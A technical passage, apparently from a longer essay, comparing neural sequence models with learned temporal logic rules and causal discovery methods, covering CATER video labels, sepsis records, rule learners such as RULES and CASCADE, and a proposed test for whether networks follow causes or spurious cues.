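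The composite events are all the possible relations between two atomic events. The 14 types of atomic event give 14 × 14 = 196 "before" relations, including those between two events of the same type. "After" adds nothing, because "A after B" is the same as "B before A". "During" adds 105, because the order of the two events doesn't matter. That makes 301 labels, each with a rule of a single relation. On average, 53 of the labels are true of a video.

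Samel and colleagues trained a detector to find the atomic events. Its accuracy was 96.6% overall but only 76.9% for rotations. They gave its output to Neural TLP and to two versions of an LSTM, one of which used attention to combine its hidden states. A third method, Temporal MAP, found relations the same way as Neural TLP but, instead of being trained, counted how often each relation occurred with each label.

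The researchers measured rule recovery with Hits@k, the share of rules for which the correct match between rule and label is among the top k candidates, so Hits@1 counts only first choices. They measured label prediction with mean average precision. For each label, they ranked the videos by the model's score. At each video for which the label was true, they calculated the share of true cases among the videos ranked up to and including that one. The label's average precision is the average of these shares. For example, if the only true cases come first and third in the ranking, it is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean of this value over all the labels.

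| Method | Hits@1 | Hits@5 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural TLP | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Temporal MAP | 0.27 | 0.28 | not given |
| LSTM with attention | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Girdhar and Ramanan report that random scores give a mean average precision of 0.195 on this task, so the LSTM had learned a lot about the labels. But its Hits@5 was 0.04, barely above the 0.017 expected from guessing.

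Within Neural TLP, better prediction also went with worse rules, though the differences were much smaller. A version without smoothing or the weight penalty predicted labels slightly better than one with both (0.693 against 0.681), but its Hits@1 was lower (0.83 against 0.915). This modestly supports the idea that the training score doesn't favour the right rules.

Samel and colleagues also cite three large video networks as models that predict better by picking up spurious signals. But these networks scored 0.44, 0.64 and 0.73, so two of them predicted worse than Neural TLP, and nobody tried to extract rules from any of them. The rule-recovery test didn't include a Transformer either.

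### How the researchers extracted the LSTM's rules

An LSTM has no explicit list of rules, so Samel and colleagues had to infer them from its outputs. For each of the 301 rules, they built an artificial timeline that contained only the rule's two atomic events, clearly in the relation the rule specifies. They fed the timeline to the trained LSTM and took the label with the highest output as the LSTM's label for that rule.

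The idea is sensible because labels in CATER are correlated. A video in which A comes before B and B comes before C also has A before C, so a network might predict the label for A and C partly from the other two relations. Testing it on a timeline without B would expose this. If the network had learned the relation between A and C directly, it should need only those two events to predict the label.

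However, the artificial timelines were also very unlike the training videos. They had two events and about one true label, while the training videos could contain up to 20 movements and had 53 true labels on average. The LSTM might have used the order of events correctly in crowded videos and still have produced meaningless output on the artificial ones, much as a network that counts button presses correctly can fail on an unfamiliar count.

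*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) analyses this problem for text classifiers. Researchers often explain such a network by deleting words from its input and measuring how the prediction changes. In one example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then replaces the word with a blank. The model never saw a blank in training, so its answer depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. The change in the prediction is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned from the data.

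The same objection applies to time series. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) warns that explanations can be unreliable when they are based on altered inputs that stray from the original data. It measures this distance and finds that ordinary masking produces inputs considerably further from the original data than its own method does.

Hase and colleagues propose including stripped-down inputs in training so that the networks become familiar with them. When they added a copy of each text with at least half of its words removed, the networks lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. This is harder to do with CATER because removing events makes some labels false, so someone would have to work out the new labels from the rules. If the training data then included isolated pairs with their correct labels, the LSTM would learn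 the test answers during training.

Another weakness of the readout is that it favours common labels, even when the input is familiar. For Neural TLP, the researchers took each label and looked for the best rule, but for the LSTM they took each rule and looked for the label with the highest output. Suppose label A is true of half the training videos and label B of 5%. When the researchers feed in the pair of events that defines B, the LSTM's output for B rises from 5% to 30%, while its output for A is 40%. The readout assigns the pair to A and counts a miss, even though the LSTM responded strongly to the right pair. Comparing B's output across all 301 timelines might well have picked out the correct one.

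The labels in CATER probably differ in frequency, because every video contains a cone and a snitch while the other objects vary. It is unclear how much this lowered the LSTM's score. But a score of zero from a readout with two such faults can't show that the LSTM failed to learn the rules.

### What Neural TLP had built in

Neural TLP had built-in formulas for "before", "during" and "after", the same three relations that define the labels in CATER, so it didn't have to learn that the order of two events matters. Every correct rule was therefore a single entry in a table that Neural TLP had already computed, and training only had to match entries to labels.

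Temporal MAP learned only counts but still recovered 27% of the rules, which gives an idea of how much this helped. Neural TLP recovered 91%, so learning still made a large difference. Much of the gain came from adjusting the formulas to a noisy detector. Hits@1 fell to 0.67 when the researchers fixed the number that scales the detector's scores, and to 0.68 when they fixed the shift and scale in the softmax.

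The comparison is a poor test of what LSTMs learn because Neural TLP, unlike an LSTM, can express its predictions only through temporal relations. Building in the right relations is still a legitimate way to get readable rules, and an engineer who knows that order matters should use that knowledge.

### Videos with fewer labels

Samel and colleagues also tested the trained models on data with fewer true labels per video, and the LSTM immediately lost its lead. The last column of the table is a calculation for comparison, explained below.

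| True labels per video | Share of the 301 labels | LSTM | Neural TLP | Precision with constant error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 17.6% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 13.3% | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 10.0% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 6.6% | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Some of the decline comes from how the score works. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the area under a precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, depends on how common the true cases are. For random guesses, it equals their share. Chance level therefore fell from about 0.18 to about 0.03, and the LSTM's 0.27 in the last row is a larger multiple of chance than its 0.75 in the first.

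To find out how large this effect might be, suppose that a classifier detects a share r of the true cases and wrongly accepts a share f of the false ones. If a share $\pi$ of all cases are true, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The last column uses r = 0.7 and f = 0.05. The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, but its precision falls from 0.75 to 0.32 because true cases become rarer. Precision at one threshold isn't the same as mean average precision, so the column is only a rough guide. *CoCoScore*, a paper on text mining, accounts for differences in how common true cases are by adjusting all its scores to a data set in which 10% of cases are true. The CATER comparison has no such adjustment.

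Rarer labels can't explain the whole pattern, though. Between 53 and 40 labels, the LSTM's score halves, while the classifier with constant error rates loses only 0.07. Neural TLP also loses 0.20 at this step. After that, the LSTM and Neural TLP both decline slowly. Something besides label frequency seems to have changed between the original videos and the rest, and it hurt the LSTM more.

One possible explanation is that the LSTM may have depended on the usual density of movements, since a video with fewer true labels usually has fewer of them. The way the researchers produced the data could also matter. They report only that they changed the frequency of the labels, but for their tests of longer rules, they simulated the detector's output instead of making new videos. If they did the same here, the largest drop would coincide with the switch from real detections to simulated ones.

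The LSTM's drop in performance is a weakness for anyone who wants to use it on sparser data. But it isn't evidence that the LSTM learned a spurious regularity, since the researchers don't identify any cue that the change broke. Having fewer events makes chains such as A, B, C rarer, which could hurt a network that relied on them, but it also makes the input less dense.

If the LSTM's predictions deteriorate this much at 40 labels per video, its output is even less trustworthy in the readout, where a timeline has about one label. The failure to recover rules and the failure on changed data may therefore have the same cause, so they shouldn't count as two independent signs that the LSTM learned the wrong thing.

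### Longer rules

All the rules in the original CATER data consist of one relation, but the rule for a strike needs two. Samel and colleagues therefore simulated detections for 100 rules at a time, with up to four relations per rule. They relaxed the measure to Hits@10, so the correct rule only had to be among the top ten. Neural TLP's scores were:

| Longest rule in the data | Rules with 1 relation | 2 relations | 3 relations | 4 relations |
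|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 relation | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| 2 relations | 0.80 | 0.09 | – | – |
| 3 relations | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 | – |
| 4 relations | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neural TLP found only 9% of the two-relation rules even when the data contained no rules longer than that. Temporal MAP found none of them in that data, but in the hardest data it scored 0.04 for two-relation rules, slightly above Neural TLP's 0.02. Recovery improved with more training data and worsened as the timeline held more events. The shortlist and the additive formula probably contribute to the failures, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

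These failures occurred on data whose true rules Neural TLP could express exactly. They do not show that it learned spurious signals, because its search may have missed the right combination. The LSTM's low score calls for the same caution. Neural TLP's failures also do not show that long rules cannot be learned, since later rule learners, such as the one described in *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026), recover rules with several conditions from synthetic sequences.

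### Rules for patients with sepsis

The second test used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Samel and colleagues selected 2,023 patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, and tried to predict whether each patient's urine output was normal. Doctors had suggested urine output as a sign of how well the circulation was working. The records gave about 3,800 examples and 82 atomic events, which were drugs and measurements such as "high calcium".

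Neural TLP predicted the outcome about as well as the other models, with a mean average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the LSTM and 0.75 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But doctors judged only 3 of Neural TLP's top 50 rules to be relevant, and none of Temporal MAP's. The researchers didn't report any rules from the LSTM, so this test doesn't compare its rule recovery with Neural TLP's.

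The doctors' judgement that a rule was correct or plausible is weaker evidence than a match with a known rule. The doctors had also helped choose the measurements and given feedback during the work, so their judgement wasn't fully independent.

One of the three rules links normal urine output to a patient drinking water after high readings for blood oxygen and carbon dioxide. Drinking could contribute to urine output directly, or it could be a sign that the patient was awake and recovering, in which case recovery would be a common cause of both. The records don't show which explanation is correct, and none of the three rules includes a drug. Samel and colleagues therefore call the rules "observed facts" rather than treatment rules, and suggest using them to select variables for further study.

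## Whether learned rules are closer to the causes

Researchers usually learn temporal rules the same way they train networks, by adjusting them until they predict recorded events well. So a learned rule such as "If the valve opens before the pump starts, the tank fills" isn't necessarily causal, even though it looks more like a statement about causes than the hidden state of an LSTM does. The rule is much easier to test, though, because people can read it.

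### Rules that raise or lower a rate

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Point Processes*, used rules to model how often an event occurs. The rate of the outcome at time t, given the history, is

$$\lambda^*(t) = \exp\Big(b(t) + \sum_f w_f\,\phi_f(t)\Big).$$

Here $b(t)$ sets the rate without any rules, and $w_f$ is the weight of rule f. The feature $\phi_f(t)$ counts the combinations of past events that satisfy the rule's conditions, with a positive sign for rules of the form "if A, then C" and a negative sign for "if A, then not C".

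Suppose the rule is "if a valve opens before a pump starts, then an overflow alarm sounds", with a weight of 0.2. The valve opened at minutes 1 and 3, and the pump started at minutes 2 and 4. Three of the four valve-pump pairs are in the right order, so the rule multiplies the alarm rate by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. Since clocks are imprecise, the model can use a smooth test of order instead of a strict one, so that two almost simultaneous events count as about half a pair.

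Doctors wrote the rules in Li and colleagues' model, and training set only the weights and a few other parameters. After training on records of 4,000 sepsis patients, the model predicted survival correctly for 68% of 100 test patients, compared with 44% for an LSTM and 54% for a Bayesian network built from the same rules. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored at least 50%, so the LSTM was probably badly trained, and its low score is weak evidence against LSTMs in general.

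They also tested whether the weights carried over to different patients. A model trained on 300 patients aged 19 to 44 got 63.7% right on patients aged 65 to 90, compared with 61.5% for a model trained on 50 older patients. This is encouraging, but the first model was trained on six times as many patients.

The most doubtful step was reading the weights as drug effects. Heparin, a blood thinner, made up 12.8% of all drug use, but its rule had little weight, and Li and colleagues concluded that such drugs had worked less well than doctors expected. However, doctors choose drugs according to how ill a patient is. Suppose a drug raises survival among severely ill patients from 50% to 60%, doctors give it only to them, and 90% of other patients survive without it. Patients who get the drug survive less often than the rest, even though it helps. Because Li and colleagues didn't allow negative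 weights, a rule linking this drug to survival could get a weight of zero.

### Searching for rules

Writing rules by hand works only if experts already know them. *Explaining Point Processes by Learning Interpretable Temporal Logic Rules* (2022) therefore introduced a search that alternates between proposing rules and re-estimating their weights. In *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a network to build each rule piece by piece, rewarding it based on how much the rule would improve the fit to the data.

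*Latent Logic Tree Extraction for Event Sequence Explanation from LLMs* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose rules and event data to weight them. It reports that a GPT model predicted events less well when numbers replaced the events' names. The names evidently supply knowledge that the sequences alone don't contain.

All these methods favour rules that make the recorded events more probable, which is the same score that many neural networks train on.

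Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Temporal Point Processes*, made the search itself trainable. Each event type has a fixed vector $k_j$, and a rule consists of several slots, each with a trainable vector $q_l$. The probability that slot l selects event type j is

$$w_{lj} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot k_j / \tau)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_l \cdot k_{j'} / \tau)},$$

where a small $\tau$ makes the choice nearly all-or-nothing. A slot can also select a dummy event, which makes the rule shorter. Further slots choose between "before", "after", "equal" and no constraint for each pair of events. The rules then add to the outcome's rate instead of multiplying it.

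The method learns one rule at a time, removing the sequences that each rule explains before searching the rest for another, and then adjusts all the rules together at the end. Learning them separately keeps the search simple, but the method could miss a cause when a cue accompanies it. In the tank example, a learner that found the lamp first would remove most of the runs that could have revealed the valve and the pump.

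Yang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 30 event types and one to three true rules. They counted a rule as correct only if it matched a true one exactly. Their method recovered 93% of the rules on average, compared with 49% for earlier methods, and was about 112 times as fast. The table compares the best of four runs for three of the methods on one data set. TELLER is the search from 2022, and CLUSTER is another earlier method.

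| Source | First rule for Y (weight) | Second rule for Y (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | X1, X2 and X3, with X1 before X2 (0.40) | X4 and X5, with X4 after X5 (0.80) |
| Yang and colleagues | X1, X2 and X3, with X1 before X2 (0.40) | X4 and X5, with X4 after X5 (0.79) |
| CLUSTER | X1 (0.40) | X2, X4 and X5, with X5 before X4 (0.58) |
| TELLER | X5 (0.73) | X4 and X5, with X4 after X5 (0.76) |

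Most of the wrong rules are fragments or mixtures of the right ones. For example, TELLER's rule "if X5, then Y" includes a real cause but is wrong about the effect of X5 alone.

On a similar data set with three rules, the methods differed much less in prediction error than in rule recovery. The average error in predicting when the outcome would occur was 24.9 for the new method, 26.0 for CLUSTER and 27.8 for TELLER. A Transformer without any rules had an error of 26.2. So a model can predict fairly well without recovering the true rules correctly, even when those rules are simple.

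### Rules with delays

Bauerschmidt and colleagues built a rule learner that predicts the type of the next event, given the time it occurs. They call the rule network RULES, and they call its combination with a second network RUNES.

Each condition in a rule names an event and a range of delays, such as "a computer case 1 to 43 days ago". A rule applies if all its conditions hold:

$$a_j = \bigwedge_{(v,\Delta) \in A_j} \; \bigvee_{l} \; \big[\, x_l = v \text{ and } t - t_l \in \Delta \,\big].$$

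Here $A_j$ is the set of conditions of rule j, $x_l$ is an earlier event at time $t_l$, and t is the time of the event to be predicted. The symbol ∨ means "or", so each condition needs only one matching event.

Gradient descent can't adjust yes-or-no conditions directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the answer the same. Training therefore starts with soft conditions and gradually sharpens them, a process called annealing. The basic function is $1/(1+e^{-x/\tau})$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises its value from 0.62 to 0.99 for x = 0.5 and lowers it from 0.38 to 0.01 for x = −0.5. RULES sharpens the individual conditions and then their combinations, until every rule either applies or doesn't.

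Each rule that applies adds a score to every possible next event, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Bauerschmidt and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for computer parts. Suppose that a customer bought a case 10 days ago and a processor 5 days ago:

| Contribution | Motherboard | Power supply | Processor | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
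| Case 3–15 days ago | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −3.4 |
| Case 1–43 days ago and processor 2–21 days ago | 2.3 | 2.4 | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| **Total** | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −6.3 |
| **Probability** | 91% | 8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

If the customer had bought the case 30 days ago, the rule in the second row would no longer apply. The power supply would then become the most likely purchase, at 56%, with the motherboard at 42%.

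To turn the scores into a readable rule, the researchers keep the outcome with the highest score and any others with scores close to it. The two-condition rule becomes "if a case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago, then a motherboard or a power supply". They drop rules whose scores hardly vary between outcomes, because those rules barely affect the prediction.

After training, they freeze the rules and train a Transformer to add corrections to the totals. Freezing prevents this residual network from taking over what the rules have learned. It also lets anyone see how much of a prediction comes from each rule and how much from the Transformer.

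### Recovering planted rules

Bauerschmidt and colleagues first trained RULES on ten data sets of random events, and it correctly found no rules. They then planted 20 rules, each with one to eight conditions, in sequences with 128 event types. The standard data set had 1,024 sequences of about 100 events each.

When a learned rule and a true rule have the same events, their match is scored by how much their delay ranges overlap. For example, a learned range of 2–12 days and a true range of 2–21 days score 10/19, or 0.53. The learned rules matched true ones well, but the true rules matched learned ones less well, because RULES often shortened long rules and missed some entirely.

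It may shorten the rules because even four conditions rarely hold together by chance. With 128 event types, a given type appears in a ten-step window by chance about 7.5% of the time, so four such conditions hold together by chance only about 0.003% of the time. A rule that checks four of eight conditions can therefore predict almost perfectly, and adding the other four would barely improve it. But if the outcome needs all eight events, the rule leaves out half of the causes, and preventing any one of those four would also stop the outcome.

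The test also contained only planted rules and random noise, with no hidden common causes. The results are good evidence that RULES can find rules of the right form, but they don't show whether it can distinguish a cause from a cue.

### What the gap in accuracy means

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on five real data sets. The lookup table is a simpler method that predicts from what usually followed the last few events in the training data.

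| Data | Number of rules | Rules alone | Rules with residual network | Transformer | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public holidays | 26 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bach chorales | 33 | 21.0 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Commits (authors of software changes) | 51 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
| Rolling Mill (steel production logs) | 77 | 34.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Amazon purchases | 42 | 6.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 15.2 |

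For Commits, predictions probably look worse with the residual network only by chance. Over four runs, the averages were 17.2% for the rules alone and 17.1% with the residual network.

On Rolling Mill, the Transformer predicts twice as well as the rules. It might be using real structure that the rules can't express. A rule in RULES can check whether an event occurred within a certain period but not how often, so it can't track whether a pump is running if the same button turns it on and off. The Transformer might also be using cues, or the rule learner might have missed rules it could have expressed.

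For Rolling Mill, missed rules are the best explanation. The lookup table reached 67.6% accuracy using at most the last three events. Events in these logs are evenly spaced, so each of the table's 9,583 entries could be rewritten as a rule with exact delays, but RULES had room for only 200 rules and kept 77. When the researchers instead used patterns from a separate search algorithm as conditions, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 54.2%. Simplifying the learned rules had also lowered accuracy, from 43.1% to 34.1%.

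The gap therefore can't measure how much the Transformer relies on spurious regularities. Many of the missing patterns are simple enough to write as rules, and they could be either causes or cues.

On Amazon, one or more rules applied in only 17% of predictions, so the residual network made most predictions without them. The rules faithfully explain what RULES computes, since it applies exactly those conditions, but they explain only part of what the combined system does.

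### Rules that predict without naming causes

The rule "if Good Friday was three days ago, today is Easter Monday" has no exceptions in the holiday data, but Good Friday doesn't cause Easter Monday. The church calendar sets both dates, and if a government abolished Good Friday as a public holiday, Easter Monday wouldn't move. The calendar is a hidden common cause, like the unrecorded voltage that controls both the lamp and the tank.

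Other rules have the same weakness. People who have just bought a case and a processor are probably building a computer, and that plan leads them to buy a motherboard. If a shop gave cases and processors to random customers, some might buy a motherboard, but probably far fewer than the rule predicts.

One of the rules Yang and colleagues report for intensive care patients links low urine output to abnormal blood urea and lactate. Failing kidneys leave urea in the blood and also reduce urine output, so the abnormal urea may be a sign of kidney failure rather than the cause of the low output. Yang and colleagues support their rules with medical literature, but a rule can agree with the literature and still identify only a useful warning sign.

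The Amazon data give only the day of each purchase, so Bauerschmidt and colleagues put purchases from the same day in alphabetical order. According to one learned rule, a shirt is followed on the same day by a sweatshirt, sweater, skirt, tunic, suspenders, shorts or another shirt. None of these comes before "shirt" in the alphabet. In all 13 rules that depend only on same-day purchases, no outcome comes before the condition alphabetically. The products are often related, but their order in these rules comes from the researchers' sorting, not the customers.

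Some other rules look like coincidences. One predicts snow pants or hair rollers after laundry detergent and contact lens cleaner. Another, about deodorant and pajamas, was right every time it applied in training, but it applied only twice. Bauerschmidt and colleagues note that users can easily filter out such rules because they rest on so few cases. But this filter wouldn't remove the shirt rule, because alphabetical order holds throughout the data.

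Rule sets can also change from one run to the next, as Bauerschmidt and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracy of the finished rules hardly varied on four of the five data sets and had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points on Commits, but those runs retrained only the final scores for a single set of conditions. Before that step, accuracy on Rolling Mill had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points between runs. Settings matter too. On Commits, the rules' accuracy fell from 19.6% to 12.7% when the researchers let them look back 48 events instead of 24, while the Transformer's accuracy hardly changed. Different rule sets may describe the same pattern in different ways, but an engineer shouldn't treat the rules from one run as a complete list of causes.

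### What readability makes possible

The shirt rule also illustrates the best argument for rules. Anyone who reads it and knows how the researchers sorted the data can see what went wrong. The Transformer trained on the same purchases could have learned the same pattern, but someone would have had to suspect it and design a test to find it.

Experts can check a list of 42 rules in an afternoon. Yang, Wang and colleagues asked doctors to verify the rules their method learned from patient records, and used the corrections in their experiments. Expert review can catch rules that make no medical sense, but it is less likely to catch plausible rules that are wrong, and it may remove true rules that surprise the experts.

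An intervention is a better check, and a rule gives an experimenter most of what is needed to run one, including which event to set, how long to wait and which outcome to count. A shop could randomly choose some customers who have just bought a case, give them a processor, and compare their motherboard purchases over the next three weeks with those of the other case buyers. To test a network's hidden state this way, a researcher first has to extract a claim from it, and different readouts can produce different claims from the same network.

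This is a strong argument for using rules to generate hypotheses. But it doesn't make an untested rule more likely to be causal than an untested link extracted from a Transformer. The rule might even be less reliable, if the search was too limited to find the real cause and returned only a fragment of it or a cue.

### Methods that look for causal links

Another approach builds causal assumptions into the model. Cüppers, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery from Event Sequences by Local Cause-Effect Attribution*, object that under Granger's definition, baking a cake counts as a cause of the birthday. Their method, CASCADE, instead assumes that each individual event of type i triggers an individual event of type j with probability $\alpha$, after a random delay. Events that nothing triggered occur at random.

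CASCADE chooses the causal graph that gives the shortest total description of the data. The total includes the bits needed to write down the graph and its delays and to record the events given the graph. A link is worth including only if it reduces this total. The algorithm starts with event types that seem to have no causes, adds links from them, and removes links that are no longer needed. For example, if fire produces smoke and smoke sets off an alarm, the link from fire to alarm should disappear once the graph includes the smoke.

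For delayed effects, the description length can show the direction of a link. If power dips cause a machine to restart a few minutes later, knowing when the dips occurred reduces the number of bits needed to record the restarts, but knowing when the restarts occurred doesn't do the same for the next dips.

Cüppers and colleagues also prove a result for effects that appear simultaneous with their causes, as they would in a log that records only the day. The theorem requires that the cause sometimes occurs without triggering the effect, and that this happens more often than the effect occurs without the cause. Suppose that an average month has ten dips, eight of which trigger a restart, and one more restart with no recorded cause. Both conditions hold, since two dips trigger no restart and only one restart is unexplained.

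But the preference for dips as the cause depends mostly on this condition. If the dips occur at random times, a model in which restarts cause dips can produce exactly the same logs with the same probabilities. In that model, there are nine restarts a month, eight of which trigger a dip, and two other dips occur on their own. The logs then can't support one direction over the other, so the preference has to come from the assumption.

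CASCADE also assigns each effect to a single earlier event, so it can't represent a strike that needs a pitch, a swing and a miss. *Causal Discovery from Interval-Based Event Sequences* (Cornanguer, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2026) extends the approach to events with duration and to causes that interact. Its method also identifies which occurrences produced each effect, so an engineer can check specific cases.

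Cüppers and colleagues report that CASCADE recovered the true graphs in simulations without adding false links. They assume, however, that there are no hidden common causes. In the ward with the unrecorded infection, a rash follows most fevers exactly two days later. With enough patients, a link from fever to rash would shorten the description, so CASCADE would include it even though preventing the fever wouldn't prevent the rash.

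## How to test a trained network against explicit rules

Samel and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the LSTM failed because it learned the wrong regularities or because the readout missed the right ones. A test could distinguish these explanations by using data with a known rule and a known cue, editing the test sequences one feature at a time, and comparing any extracted rule with the network's outputs on the edited sequences. The test below is a proposal, and all its scores for the tank are calculated rather than measured. Researchers have already tried most of its steps separately.

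### Data with a known rule and a known cue

Each simulated run of the tank is a list of 20 events. The valve opens and the pump starts, in either order, and later the lamp turns green or red. The other 17 are routine events, such as sensor checks, that affect nothing. As before, the tank fills with probability 0.9 if the valve opens first and 0.1 if the pump starts first. The network has to predict whether the tank fills.

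Three versions of the data would bring out the differences between the three views:

| Version | Lamp shows the true order | Log gives the wrong order | Accuracy of following the log | Accuracy of following the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% of runs | never | 90% | 86% |
| Perfect cue | always | never | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty log | 95% of runs | 10% of runs | 82% | 86% |

If the hopeful view is right, networks trained on enough clean data should follow the order. Sceptics would expect some networks to follow the lamp anyway, perhaps because a colour is easier to learn than an order. The other two versions cover the cases where the lamp is as good a guide as the log or a better one.

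An experimenter would train LSTMs, Transformers and a rule learner on each version. The rule learner helps show whether the order could be learned from the data. But its search can fail too, so Bauerschmidt and colleagues also tested a copy of their rule learner with the true conditions built in. A similar copy for the tank would show how well the rules can predict when the search doesn't fail.

### Why one run is not enough

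In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) ran an experiment much like the version with a perfect cue. They trained small Transformers on documents that gave an old value for a fact several times and then a new value once, and the networks had to name the current value. "Choose the latest value" and "choose the rarest value" gave the same answer for every training document. All 75 networks they analysed were at least 99.9% accurate, so an ordinary test couldn't show which rule each one used.

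To separate the rules, Liao and Liang rewrote all but one copy of the old value as copies of the new one. The latest value and the document's length stayed the same, but the old value was now the rarest. A network that relies on rarity should shift towards the old value. In one setting, three networks that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, shifted this way in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. The standard error with 400 documents was about 2.5 percentage points, so more documents wouldn't have removed the disagreement. In another run, the direction of the shift reversed late in training while accuracy stayed the same.

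When two rules always agree in training, this is good evidence for the third view. It doesn't show what happens when a cue is right 95% of the time, because the training score then favours the true cause.

It also shows why the tank test needs many seeds and measurements at several points in training. If one network in ten follows the lamp, the chance of missing this behaviour is 73% with three runs and 4% with 30.

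### Editing one feature at a time

The experimenter swaps the valve and the pump in the log and leaves everything else unchanged, including the lamp, the number of events and their times. In the clean version, the lamp disagrees with the order in 5% of the training runs, so a mismatch is unusual but not new to the network. With a perfect cue, no training run contains a mismatch, so an odd answer could partly reflect an unfamiliar input.

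Removing the lamp is harder. A routine event can replace it to keep the length at 20, but every training run had a lamp, so a run without one would be unfamiliar to the network. Setting the lamp's colour by coin toss avoids this problem.

In the tank example, only the order matters, so a longer gap between the valve and the pump shouldn't change the prediction. The delay would matter under a different rule, such as one in which the tank usually fills only if the pump starts within ten minutes of the valve. Moving the pump from five minutes after the valve to fifteen would then lower the true probability from 0.9 to 0.1. A network that had learned the order but not the time limit would make the same prediction for both delays.

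The test also needs an edit that should not change the network's output, such as swapping two routine events. As a similar check, Liao and Liang edited the same number of words about a different fact, and the networks' answers hardly changed.

The table gives the predictions for four imaginary networks trained on the clean version. "Half each" follows the order in half the runs and the lamp in the rest, perhaps because it loses track of the order when the valve and the pump are far apart. "Weighted" combines both in every run, using

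$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.6\,o + 0.8\,c,$$

where p is the predicted probability of a full tank, o is 1 if the valve came first and −1 otherwise, and c is 1 for green and −1 for red.

| Measurement | Order | Lamp | Half each | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary runs | 90% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the lamp set at random | 90% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the lamp's association reversed | 90% | 14% | 52% | 90% |
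| Change in p when valve and pump swap | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 on average | 0.61 |
| Change in p when the lamp changes colour | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 on average | 0.23 |
| Change in p when two routine events swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted network is as accurate as the one that uses only the order, because the order always outweighs the lamp in its yes-or-no predictions. The lamp affects only the probabilities. When the valve comes first, changing the lamp from green to red lowers the predicted probability from 0.92 to 0.69. The training loss would hardly reveal this, since it averages only about 0.008 nats above the minimum of 0.325.

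A network that relies on the order but handles edited logs badly could also score 70% with a random lamp. Reversing the lamp's association distinguishes it from the mixed network, because the mixed network falls to 52% while the order-based one should stay near 70%.

Thirty runs edited to make the lamp random are enough to tell the two pure strategies apart. If an experimenter classifies a network as following the order when it gets at least 22 right, she will misclassify either kind less than 1% of the time. Measuring a mixture takes more runs. For a network that follows the order half the time, estimating that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 2,000 runs with a random lamp or 660 with the lamp's association reversed. Swapping the valve and the pump would take only about 380, because the experimenter counts how often the guess changes, so the tank's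 random behaviour adds no noise.

Errors would be more informative if the test had more than two possible outcomes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted a signal that matched the right answer in training but not in the test, and measured a "shortcut rate", the share of test answers that matched the signal. A network that guesses at random would match the lamp half the time with two outcomes but only 10% of the time with ten, so frequent matches with ten outcomes would be much stronger evidence that the network uses the lamp.

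### Whether order matters at all

Before testing a network's knowledge of order on other data, a researcher should check that the task requires that knowledge. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) compared Transformers that read the events within Ethereum blockchain transactions in their true order with Transformers that read them shuffled. The average F1 for recognising trades was 0.943 with the true order and 0.953 with the shuffled order. For recognising forced sales of collateral, it was 0.947 with the true order and 0.948 with the shuffled order. A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a network uses the order.

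*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) found instead that, in about 63,000 patient records, shuffling each patient's events made most of the network's scores worse, though the network identified more of the patients who went to hospital. The result shows that the network was sensitive to order, but it had trained only on ordered records, so some of the damage may have come from the unfamiliar input.

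A complete shuffle also can't show which part of the order matters. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) shuffles events within small windows, then within larger ones, and finally across the whole sequence. If shuffling within small windows makes the predictions worse, the network depends on the order of neighbouring events.

### Keeping the edits plausible

Some edits produce impossible logs. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an estate agency that may check an application by hand only after an automatic check. Swapping the two checks might change a network's prediction, but the agency would never do them in that order.

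Their method searches for small edits that change the prediction without breaking such rules. They write the agency's rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

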